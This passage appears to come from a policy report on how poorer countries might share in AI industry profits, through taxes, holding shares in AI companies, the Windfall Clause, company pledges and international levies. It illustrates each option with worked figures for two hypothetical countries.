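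The protocol could not prevent a Section 301 investigation, but it might make retaliation harder to justify if dozens of countries applied the same rule to American, Chinese and European companies. Some American businesses evidently think the text could affect them. In August, after the US government had left the negotiations, negotiators received *NFTC Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol on the Taxation of Income* (2026) from the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group in Washington.

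### VAT and joint action

VAT is the least exposed of these taxes to trade pressure. Local and foreign sellers charge the same rate, and every EU country has a VAT, so the United States would find it hard to single out a poor country for having one. The American trade agreements forbid only discriminatory VAT. UN negotiators generally agreed to leave VAT out of the services protocol, so joining the protocol would not limit a country's VAT.

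Governments still have to design VAT rules carefully. Indonesia can require a foreign digital company to collect VAT once its sales there reach 600 million rupiah a year, while local businesses have to register only at 4.8 billion. The United States could call that de facto discrimination. Trump has also complained about VAT itself, arguing that it favours exporters in countries that refund it at the border. But VAT takes little from AI companies' profits, which is partly why the United States objects to it less.

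A regional bloc could risk a tax that does take some of those profits. If the United States puts a 10% tariff on clothes from Country L alone, American shops can order from its neighbours instead. Suppose Country L loses 40% of its $500 million in sales, or $200 million. If ten neighbouring exporters adopted the same tax and faced the same tariff, the shops would have fewer other suppliers. Country L might lose only 15%, or $75 million, and American shoppers would pay more of the cost. The $75 million loss is still far more than Country L's tax would raise, so the bloc helps only if it is large enough to deter the United States from imposing the tariff.

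Even a bloc as large as the EU has faced US trade threats. The United States can also offer one member a better deal for leaving the group. South-East Asian countries would now find joint action difficult, because Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia have each negotiated separately. Malaysia has even agreed to consult Washington before making any digital trade agreement that threatens "essential U.S. interests". African governments are freer to act together, and they already negotiate as a group at the UN. They are vulnerable through the American programme that lets many African goods enter duty-free, because the US president reviews each country's eligibility every year.

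## Owning shares in AI companies

A country that taxes foreign AI companies risks American tariffs on its exports. Buying their shares carries no such risk, and a government with dollars can do it without a treaty. As a shareholder, the government receives a small part of the profit the companies make from customers everywhere, not only in its own country.

### Why a poor country might want capital

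Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if robots and AI could do everything workers do, nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of capital. Until now, production has required both capital and labour. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the owners of capital save more, each extra machine earns them less and wages rise. If machines could do all the work themselves, extra ones would stay useful however many there were.

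Poorer countries would then lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment that made under-used workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that once machines can replace those workers, each country's income per person will stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with. Minerals would not help much, because natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. Foreigners also own many of the natural resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

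Countries start from very unequal positions. If the world's listed shares are worth about $150 trillion, they average about $18,000 per person worldwide. Shares worth 5% of GDP would come to $50 per person in Country L and $200 in Country M.

Growiec and colleagues favour policies including "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake in productive assets. But their formula for income in a country behind the technological frontier leaves out the country's earnings on capital abroad. These earnings can be added as r × F, where F is the country's foreign assets and r is their annual rate of return.

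Suppose AI reduces total wages in Country L by $1.5 billion a year, or 5% of GDP, while share prices triple. If the country had started with $1.5 billion of shares, they would now be worth $4.5 billion, and spending 4% of that each year would provide $180 million, or 12% of the lost wages. To replace all the lost wages, it would have needed to start with $12.5 billion of shares, about 42% of its GDP.

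### Replies to the essay

Economists responded to Trammell and Patel within days, and Trammell added several notes in January 2026. Tom Holden had pointed out that a tax on consumption could also equalise what people have to spend. A flat consumption tax whose revenue is returned in equal payments does not discourage saving, because it costs the same whether people spend now or later. Trammell accepted this but noted that ownership would still become more concentrated. A more basic problem for a poor country like Country L is that it cannot tax what shareholders in California spend, so it depends on foreign governments to share the revenue unless it owns assets itself.

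The essay's forecast also depends on machines replacing labour completely. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that if some important work still needs people, demand for that work could soar and labour's share of income could rise. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for the full automation of work was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. But the survey dates from 2023, before most of today's AI systems existed.

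A government can value shares as insurance without knowing who is right. If labour keeps its value, Country M's factories and call centres will keep earning, and the shares will be an ordinary investment. If it doesn't, company profits should grow as wages fall. Trammell and Patel go further, advising individuals who want a lasting share of the world's wealth to take unusual risks and accept that they will probably go bust, which no finance ministry could do with public money.

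### Ways to buy

A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests in shares, bonds and other assets, suits a government with a surplus. Norway's fund, which invests oil income, is worth about $2 trillion and owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Such a fund pools a whole population's savings, so it pays low fees and can hire good managers. Few poor countries have a surplus like Norway's. A country can buy foreign assets only with foreign currency that it has earned or borrowed. A copper exporter can invest some of its income from a boom in shares, but a country that imports more than it exports usually has to borrow to buy them.

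Central banks already hold foreign assets to pay for imports and support the currency in an emergency, so most of the money is in safe bonds that they can sell quickly. A common rule of thumb is to keep enough for three months of imports. If imports equal 30% of GDP, that is $2.25 billion in Country L and $30 billion in Country M, and only reserves above that level are suitable for shares. Switzerland's central bank keeps about a quarter of its foreign currency investments in shares. It lost 132 billion francs in 2022, when bonds and shares fell together, and a country short of dollars could not risk such a loss.

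Pension funds need less liquidity because they pay out over decades, but many governments limit how much they can invest abroad. Kenya's limit is 15% of a fund's assets, while South Africa raised its limit to 45% in 2022. If Country M's pension funds held $40 billion and raised their foreign shares from 15% to 45% of assets, they would buy $12 billion of foreign shares without any public spending. The gains would go to people with pensions, who are mostly formal workers, not street traders or farmers. The government would also lose some of the main buyers of its bonds, so it might have to pay more to borrow, and the currency would probably weaken as the funds bought dollars.

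Gulf states have bought stakes directly from AI companies that had not yet listed on a stock exchange. Qatar's sovereign fund joined a funding round in September 2025 that valued Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, at $183 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Its valuation had risen about eightfold, but Qatar gained less than that because Anthropic issued new shares in between.

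Country L could not easily have done the same. Private companies choose their investors and prefer large ones, and stakes in them are hard to sell in an emergency. Trammell and Patel see unequal access as a growing problem. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, partly because outsiders find it hard to value companies whose main asset is secret technology.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

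Companies could also give shares away. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists equity in AI companies among the ways to share AI's proceeds internationally, alongside cash transfers and a global development fund. The best-known plan so far covers only the United States.

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* describes as a "national investment fund" that would let all citizens share directly in growth from AI. The fund could invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, then pay the returns directly to citizens, according to the full proposal quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The proposal leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide where the first money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence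 age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of market value on companies above a certain size, payable in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay it, a fund holding those shares would own about 22% of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975^10).

By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). The stake could be between 1% and 5%, and donated shares would replace taxpayers' money (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Country L could offer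 little such insurance, because it can neither rescue OpenAI nor affect it much through regulation.

The proposal does not give foreigners a stake in the fund. It promises one to "every citizen", and the paper is mainly about the United States, although it says solutions must ultimately be global, according to The Decoder. OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* promises research funding rather than shares. The money would go towards evaluating how AI can help people, which the paper calls especially urgent in low- and middle-income countries.

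A wider gift of shares would be large for a company but small for each recipient. If a company worth $1 trillion gave 5% of its shares to the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, each person's part would be worth about $7. Country L would hold about $220 million of shares and Country M about $735 million. At a 2% dividend, these would pay $4.4 million and $15 million a year. Companies can also promise to give away future profits without handing over any shares.

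### What foreign governments can still do

A country can buy shares without a foreign government's consent, but foreign governments can later freeze them or tax the dividends. The United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and the United States froze about $7 billion of Afghanistan's in 2021. The United States also normally takes 30% of dividends paid to investors from countries without a tax treaty. It exempts foreign governments' holdings in most cases, but an early version of a punitive tax that Congress considered in 2025 would have removed this exemption for some governments.

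Plans to share AI wealth with Americans could also reduce what foreign shareholders own. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI firms, payable to a new American sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). If the companies paid by issuing new shares, every existing owner would lose half of their stake. If these firms made up a tenth of each country's shareholdings, Country L would lose $75 million of its $1.5 billion and Country M would lose $1 billion of its $20 billion. The bill is not law. Altman's yearly levy would have a similar effect more slowly.

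### What an index fund owns

The cheapest way to buy shares is an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's market value. One such list, the MSCI World index, covers only developed markets and leaves out Taiwan and China, so a fund that follows it owns no shares in TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. An all-country index includes TSMC. Neither type of index covers private companies such as the Chinese chip designer Huawei.

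Until 2026, index funds also did not include two of the largest American AI developers. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). MSCI was due to add SpaceX to its World index on 29 June, according to wallstreetONLINE's *MSCI-World-Anleger aufgepasst! Morgen ist es soweit* (2026). It was due to add Anthropic to its large-cap index on 1 December, according to Eastmoney's *MSCI将于12月1日把Anthropic纳入大盘股指数* (2026). These listings give less reason for Trammell and Patel's worry about private ownership, but funds that buy now have missed the companies' early growth.

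They also get only a small part of each company, because most indexes count only the shares that the public can trade. SpaceX aimed for a value of $1.75 trillion, but investors could trade only about 7% of its shares on the first day, according to RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. An index would therefore count SpaceX at about $120 billion, and a fund tracking that index would buy proportionally less of its stock. The tradable proportion should rise as founders and early investors sell.

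Even so, the largest companies increasingly dominate the indexes. *SpaceX entry drives index reshuffle as market concentration rises* (Randall, 2026) reports that SpaceX's arrival increased market concentration and raised new questions about how providers design indexes. In late 2025 Nvidia alone made up about 5% of the main all-country index, so Country L's $1.5 billion would have included about $75 million of Nvidia shares. The rest would have been spread over banks, drug makers, oil companies and other firms, some of which AI may harm. Buying only AI companies would better insure the country against falling wages, but it would lose more if the AI boom ended badly.

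### What 5% of GDP would gain or lose

The table assumes that each country holds world shares worth 5% of its GDP and receives a 2% dividend. The last two rows show each country's part of the AI industry's yearly profit, assuming that listed companies earn all of it and the country owns the same fraction of every listed company.

| | Country L | Country M |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $1.5 billion | $20 billion |
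| Gain if prices triple | $3 billion | $40 billion |
| Loss if prices halve | $0.75 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly interest if financed by debt at 9% | $135 million | $1.8 billion |
| Yearly dividends at 2% | $30 million | $400 million |
| Part of AI profits, small case | $1.5 million | $20 million |
| Part of AI profits, large case | $30 million | $400 million |

In the small case, Country L's part of AI profits would be worth more than the $0.9 million it could raise from a 3% digital services tax, and none of it would come from its own AI users. Country M would get $20 million from profits, less than the $30 million from the tax. But companies reinvest much of their profit, so the shareholder would receive part of the money as a higher share price.

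If Country L instead borrowed the $1.5 billion to buy the shares, its interest payments would exceed its dividends by $105 million a year, about 9% of the $1.2 billion its government has left after paying wages and debt service. Share prices would have to rise 7% a year to cover this cost. The country would do well if prices tripled within ten years but lose money if they took twenty, because the break-even point is about sixteen years. If prices halved soon after the purchase, it would own $750 million of shares and owe $1.5 billion.

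A country with spare cash and expensive debt can buy shares or repay the debt. Repaying a 9% loan saves 9% a year with no risk, while world shares have returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900, or perhaps 7–8% before subtracting inflation. Buying shares therefore makes sense only if the government expects AI to raise profits by more than investors already assume, or if it values the shares as insurance enough to accept a lower expected return.

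Shares can also fall when AI succeeds. Trammell and Patel expect dividends to rise with automation but warn that share prices may not. A share that pays a dividend D, growing at a rate g, is worth D / (r − g), where r is the return investors demand. With a $2 dividend, growth of 5% and a required return of 7%, the share is worth $100. Suppose AI raises dividend growth to 8% but also makes borrowers across the economy compete for money, so investors demand 12%. The price drops to $50. A country that lives on the dividends would still gain over time, but one that has to sell shares to repay a loan would have to sell at the lower price.

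### Buying at a peak

Anthropic's first day of trading shows how much it can matter when investors buy. The shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By the close, investors who received shares at the offer price had gained 17%, while those who bought at the opening price had lost 13%.

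Losses from buying at a peak can last for decades. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its old level. Japan's Nikkei index took 34 years to regain its 1989 peak. In both cases, many investors were right that the technology or the country would do well, but they paid too much.

Buying in instalments reduces this risk. Suppose Country L spends $300 million a year for five years, at share prices of $100, $50, $50, $75 and $100. It ends with shares worth $2.2 billion. If it had spent the whole $1.5 billion in the first year, its shares would be worth only the $1.5 billion it paid. But if the price rose steadily from $100 to $300 over the five years, buying in instalments would leave it with shares worth $2.6 billion, compared with $4.5 billion from buying everything at the start.

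### Power stations or schools instead

A government could spend the same money at home. If Country L spent half of its $1.5 billion on solar panels at $1 million per megawatt and the rest on batteries and power lines, it would have 750 megawatts of solar capacity. At 20% of full output, the panels would generate about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 44% of the 3 billion the country uses at 100 kilowatt-hours per person. Sold at 8 cents each, they would bring in about $105 million a year, or 7% of the investment, before running costs. The businesses and clinics that got the power would gain more from it than they paid.

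Spread over ten years, $1.5 billion would instead pay for 1.5 million school places a year at $100 each. Many studies find that an extra year of school raises a person's earnings by about a tenth. But this return depends on the future value of human work, and the shares would insure against a fall in that value. Schools and power stations also earn local currency, which cannot directly pay for imported food if exports collapse.

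Country L has a much stronger case for spending at home than for buying shares in AI companies, because it uses so little electricity and two thirds of its people may be offline. Country M is better able to do both, particularly if its pension funds buy the shares.

### Keeping the money

A fund pays off only if governments leave the money in it for long enough. Nigeria saved extra oil income in its Excess Crude Account, which held about $20 billion in 2008 but less than $1 million by mid-2022. Federal and state governments had divided and spent the money, even in years when oil prices were high.

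Ghana put its safeguards into a 2011 petroleum act, which created a Stabilisation Fund for years of low oil income and a Heritage Fund for future generations. But the act lets the finance minister limit the size of the Stabilisation Fund and use the excess for other purposes. In 2020 the minister cut the limit from $300 million to $100 million to help pay for the pandemic response. The Heritage Fund survived, but it invested mainly in safe foreign bonds paying a few per cent a year. Meanwhile, the government borrowed from foreign investors at 10.75% in 2015 and stopped paying most of its foreign debts in December 2022.

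Botswana did better for longer. Its Pula Fund, which the central bank runs, has invested income from diamonds, the country's main export, in foreign bonds and shares since 1994. By 2008 the country's foreign reserves, which include the fund, had reached about $9 billion, more than four fifths of GDP and about twice the proportion that Country L would need in the earlier example. The government then drew on its savings during the financial crisis, the pandemic and a slump in diamond sales that began in 2023. The slump was partly due to new technology, which had made laboratory-grown stones cheap and cut the price of natural ones. The foreign assets helped to pay for schools and salaries while diamond income fell, but by the end of 2024 only about $3.5 billion was left.

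## International sharing of AI profits

A country with no savings to invest in shares could still receive part of the AI industry's profits if companies or their home governments agreed to give some away. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, partly because inventors draw on a worldwide store of knowledge and nobody chooses where to be born. They leave open how to deliver the benefit.

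### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal is the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises, before it becomes extremely profitable, to donate a rising share of its profits if it ever does. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, measure a company's yearly profit before tax against world output, so that the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. They use 1% of world output as a rough definition of a windfall and suggest these rates as an illustration:

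| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars, if world output is $120 trillion | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

As with an income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company that earns more always keeps more.

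When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm in the world that earned enough to owe anything. Nvidia would now owe something too. If it earned its latest quarterly profit of $65.3 billion in each of four quarters, it would make about $261 billion a year after tax and owe at least $1.4 billion, or 17 cents for every person in the world.

In the small case, a single company that earned the industry's entire $150 billion would donate 1% of the $30 billion above the clause's threshold, or $0.3 billion. Divided equally among everyone in the world, that would be about 4 cents a person, which is probably less than it would cost to send.

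In the large case, a single company with $3 trillion in profit would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $360 billion on the last $1.8 trillion. The total is $371 billion, about 12% of its profit, or $45 a person. Country M would receive $4.5 billion a year. Country L would receive $1.4 billion, twelve times what it would raise from a 25% tax on all the profit that AI companies earn from its residents.

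The payment falls sharply if several companies share the same $3 trillion:

| Who earns the profit | Total donation | Per person | Country L | Country M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $371 billion | $45 | $1.4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Two equal companies | $142 billion | $17 | $518 million | $1.7 billion |
| Three equal companies | $26 billion | $3 | $97 million | $322 million |
| Ten equal companies | $18 billion | $2 | $66 million | $220 million |

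If three equal companies split the profits, each would earn $1 trillion and stay below the 20% bracket. Twenty-five equal companies would pay nothing. The clause therefore insures the world against one dominant company but does little if several large companies share the industry, even though Country L's people would send just as much money abroad. The industry today looks more like the second case, with profits spread across chip designers, cloud companies and model developers.

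One remedy is to apply the brackets to the signatories' combined profit. Three equal companies would then owe about $124 billion each. But each company's bill would rise whenever a rival did well, and none would want to sign before the others. A flat rate is simpler. If every company gave 5% of its profit, the total would be $150 billion in the large case ($18 a person) and $7.5 billion in the small case (91 cents a person), however many companies there were. But companies would start paying a flat rate at once, and the clause appeals to them largely because they will probably never have to pay.

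### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues use an example to show how little it costs a company to promise early that it will share its profits. In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. If it earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion in 2019, so the expected cost of the promise is 1% of that, or $649 million. The drug company Gilead, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave almost two thirds as much that year.

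In return, the company could gain goodwill from customers and attract researchers who care about how their work is used. It might also make governments less likely to seize its assets. A country whose people stand to receive part of a foreign company's profits has less reason to nationalise the company's local operations, and other countries that expect payments would object if it did.

The legal argument also rests on the low expected cost. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest and courts require corporate gifts to be reasonable. As a guide, the courts use the federal tax deduction for such gifts, which is capped at 10% of taxable income. The single company in the large case would give away 12%. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it, as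 courts do with stock options. The options Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million, later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. No court has yet applied this reasoning to a windfall clause. Chinese company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", but nobody can enforce that provision.

Both arguments have weakened since 2020, because very large AI profits have become more likely. If a company now has a 10% chance of earning $3 trillion a year from 2036, the cost of signing, calculated by the same method, is about $129 billion, roughly 200 times the earlier figure. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as the prospect of a windfall became clearer, and no leading AI company is known to have signed.

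Investors may also prefer a rival that has not signed such a clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies could donate shares instead of cash and still raise money by selling new shares that have first claim on their profits. They concede that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably put its signatories at a disadvantage.

### What AI companies have pledged

OpenAI once had a rule similar to a windfall clause. From 2019 its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any further profit would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. Dennis and colleagues found in early 2025 that no other company in the AI supply chain had to give away profits above a set level, and that OpenAI was planning to drop its cap to attract investors. It dropped the cap in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%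 of the company's shares instead. Its board decides where to spend their value, and poorer countries have no fixed claim to any of it. The foundation has since listed windfall mechanisms among the ideas worth testing, without committing OpenAI to one.

On 18 October 2026, shortly before it listed on the stock exchange, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approved. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund will be an entity within the company. It might donate large sums to existing charities or pay money to "specific populations", and it will not fund lobbying or political campaigns. Anthropic has said little about which causes the fund will support.

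At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion listing valuation, 5% of the company is worth $75 billion, or about $9 for each person in the world. If the fund spent 4% of that every year, it would have $3 billion a year. That is ten times what the Windfall Clause would collect in the small case, even though that case assumes one company earns the whole industry's profit. Equal shares per person would give Country L $11 million a year and Country M $37 million, but Anthropic has not promised to divide the money equally or to spend any of it abroad.

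*You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026), an investor's newsletter, reports that Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company's shares to its fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Together with the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' gifts, about 20% of the company could go to public benefit. Diamandis also mentions a gift of SpaceX shares to American children, which would give nothing to children in Country L, and calculates that this gift and Anthropic's fund together equal about two days of American wages.

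OpenAI has also awarded grants to 14 independent projects that test economic policies for the age of AI, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). These grants pay for research and are not a form of profit sharing.

### The Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust set out to build the institution that would pay such money out. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* says the original aim was a social safety net for anyone in the world who loses their job to AI. The Trust now mainly advises governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator" and names Brown as its founder and chief executive.

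The Windfall Trust's main product so far is the Windfall Policy Atlas. *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* says that few policymakers are developing specific responses to AI's economic effects, and the Trust hopes the Atlas will give policymakers a starting point. The Trust has also worked with the non-profit Partnership on AI on a report about possible economic futures, due in autumn 2026. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* says many people at the preparatory workshops doubted that the policies under discussion would be enough if AI advanced quickly.

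The Trust has not abandoned the idea of payments to everyone. Anna Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, argues for a global dividend in the essay *The Missing Institution*. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Trust helped survey 1,041 people in 64 countries about the economic future they want from AI. That averages about 16 per country, too few to show what Kenyans or Indonesians would choose.

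Katya Klinova, who works on AI at the UN and advises the Trust, doubts that redistribution would be enough. In an essay for the Trust, she points out that redistribution depends on powerful people continuing to share with people whose work they may no longer need. She wants governments and donors to also pay for AI that solves poorer countries' own problems. An AI that discovers drugs, for example, will not necessarily be used on diseases that mainly affect the poor, because drug companies already neglect those diseases.

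### The Global Justice Fund

*Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026), from the World Inequality Lab, a research centre in Paris, proposes a Global Justice Fund that would collect money from rich people instead of AI companies. The fund would spend an average of 10.3% of world output a year from 2026 to 2060. All development aid and the budgets of the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank now total less than 0.4%.

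Most of the early money would come from a yearly wealth tax on about 1% of the world's people. In the Global Justice Project's *How to Get There*, the tax would start at ten times the world's average wealth per adult, about €1.1 million, and rise to 20% a year for fortunes above about €550 million. A global income tax would reach 90% on the highest incomes. The fund would invest much of the proceeds until, by 2035, it owned assets worth 60% of world output. Income from these assets would gradually replace the taxes.

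The fund would collect a good deal of AI wealth even though AI is not its target. Much of that wealth is in shares, which people could hand over to pay the tax. A founder with $100 billion of AI shares would give up $20 billion of them in the first year.

Each country would receive the same amount per person. These payments would average 5.7% of world output between 2036 and 2060. At today's world output, that is about $830 a person each year, more than eighteen times the Windfall Clause's $45. Country L would receive $25 billion a year, more than four fifths of its present GDP. It would have to meet targets for climate investment, education and health, and domestic inequality.

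No existing tax comes close to this plan, and the countries where most very rich people live would have to agree to it. Chancel and colleagues discuss a coalition that goes ahead without the United States or China. It could tax its own residents, but most people who have made fortunes from AI live in those two countries. Even a much smaller fund would matter to Country L, since 1% of the planned payments would bring it $250 million a year.

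### What earlier levies have raised

Governments have tried several ways of sharing money from a common resource or a global industry, and most have raised little.

The Cali Fund comes closest to a levy on technology companies. Parties to the UN biodiversity convention launched it in February 2025 to collect money from companies that profit from digital genetic sequences, many of which come from plants and microbes in poorer countries. Large companies in industries such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, and some AI firms, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Some estimates suggested this could raise $1 billion a year. But payment is voluntary, and the first contribution, in November 2025, was $1,000 from a small AI start-up.

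The World Health Organization's influenza framework has done better because companies need the virus samples it provides. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus, objecting that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under the agreement that followed in 2011, companies that use the WHO's network of flu laboratories are supposed to pay half of its running costs. Their share is about $28 million a year, or a third of a cent per person in the world, and they have paid most of it. Vaccine makers that want virus samples also sign contracts promising the WHO part of their production in a pandemic. AI companies have less need of any one country's data, so the same approach would work only for data they cannot easily replace.

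France began charging a levy on airline tickets in 2006, at first between €1 and €40 depending on distance and class. It has raised roughly €200 million a year, much of it for Unitaid, which helps poorer countries get medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Several other countries, including Chile and South Korea, introduced similar levies. France did not need a worldwide treaty because it charged passengers leaving from its own airports.

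Rich countries could do the same with AI. If their people and firms bought $400 billion of AI a year, as in the small case, a 0.5% government levy on those purchases would raise $2 billion a year. Shared equally among the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, it would bring Country L about $9 million a year, ten times what its own 3% digital services tax would raise. Country M would receive $29 million, about the same as from its own tax. Buyers would probably bear much of the levy, but those buyers would be in rich countries.

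An international agreement to share revenue can exist for decades without producing any to share, as deep-sea mining shows. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the international seabed the "common heritage of mankind", and an international authority in Jamaica is supposed to share the royalties from mining them. In 1994 governments dropped a requirement that mining companies hand over their technology, partly to persuade the United States to join, but it never did. The authority has charged companies fees to explore, but commercial mining has not begun, so there are no royalties to share. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law instead.

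### Objections to sharing

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing to include giving countries compute, data or access to AI systems as well as money. They discuss five objections that apply to all of these.

Sharing AI profits may be unnecessary if cheap AI reaches everyone anyway. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open models, and prices keep falling. But when Dennis and colleagues wrote, a month of moderate use of a leading model cost about $18, or 17% of monthly income per person in Ethiopia. The objection is convincing in the small case, where people in Country L would gain at least $9 million a year from using AI but only $1.1 million from the Windfall Clause. It is weaker in the large case, where users would gain $450 million if sellers kept half of the value they created, and a clause that bound one dominant company would bring in three times as much.

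A second worry is that donors will not pay. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income, and no court can make governments keep such promises. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with cheap, uncontroversial projects, such as internet infrastructure, while countries negotiate over larger ones. The UN Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund for AI would also depend on donors. A levy that a government collects automatically, like the French one, is easier to sustain than a donation it must approve every year.

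Sharing access to AI could also be dangerous. Someone might use a powerful model to develop a weapon, and more competitors at the frontier might mean less time for safety tests. Dennis and colleagues suggest giving countries access through an online service that the developer can monitor, instead of handing over the model. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, also proposes widening access to AI while managing the risks. Sharing money carries much less of this risk. A government could spend it on GPUs, but it would still need an export licence for the most advanced ones.

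Leading states may refuse to share what they consider strategically important. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most valuable. But rivalry can also encourage sharing, because the United States and China both want other countries to use their technology. Still, from January 2020 to September 2023, the US export credit bank approved only about $8 million of financing for foreign purchases of American AI.

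Finally, a powerful country could use sharing to pressure others. It might restrict exports and then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions, or wait until a country's hospitals relied on its AI and threaten to cut them off. Dennis and colleagues want poorer countries to help design any scheme from the beginning. They also point out that recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, while Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think technology often has advantages over aid money, which comes with conditions. An equal payment per person under a fixed formula would avoid most of those conditions, and money already received is harder to take back than access to a chatbot.

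### Enforcing a promise

A company that had signed the Windfall Clause could save billions of dollars by avoiding payment. O'Keefe and colleagues close some obvious loopholes. The clause would count the profits of all subsidiaries, so moving money between them would not help. Paying the profits out to shareholders first would break the law, because a company must set aside what it owes before it pays dividends. Selling the profitable AI to a company that has not signed would not work either, because the sale price would count as profit.

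It is harder to stop a company from spending money that it would otherwise report as profit. Salaries and much research spending reduce profit, and a company racing to build its next model can always spend more. Donated shares avoid this problem because their holders keep a claim on whatever the spending produces.

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars could also afford better lawyers than anyone who sued it. O'Keefe and colleagues propose making it pay the other side's legal fees and giving the organisations that distribute the money access to any AI that helped the company in court. They also want companies to start paying small sums in the 1% bracket long before a windfall. A company that had paid for years would find it hard to argue that it never meant to be bound by the contract. Country L has no such contract with any AI company today. It could not sue if Anthropic's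 fund spent everything in the United States, and it had no say when OpenAI dropped its cap.

The company's home government may be a bigger obstacle than the company. If the United States taxed away the $371 billion and divided it among its own 340 million people, each would get about $1,090 a year, compared with $45 if the whole world shared it. A private contract cannot prevent such a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest an independent body could decide when a tax should replace the clause. They would accept a well-designed global tax, but not a poorly designed national one.

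Companies could reduce this risk by transferring shares to a trust in a third country, which would hold them for people everywhere, early on while the shares are worth less. The US government could still freeze the shares, as it froze Afghanistan's reserves in 2021. But it would be taking property that already belonged to other people, which is harder to justify than taxing an American company before it pays.

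## Donor money and the proposed Global Fund for AI

Country L has no contract with any AI company, so outside help with AI will probably have to come from donors. Donors decide how much to give, for what and for how long, whereas a country with a right to a share of profits could demand a payment set by a formula. A right to 0.1% of the AI industry's profits would bring Country L $150 million a year in the small case and $3 billion in the large one. A donor that gave it $150 million in the small case would have no duty to give more if profits grew twentyfold.

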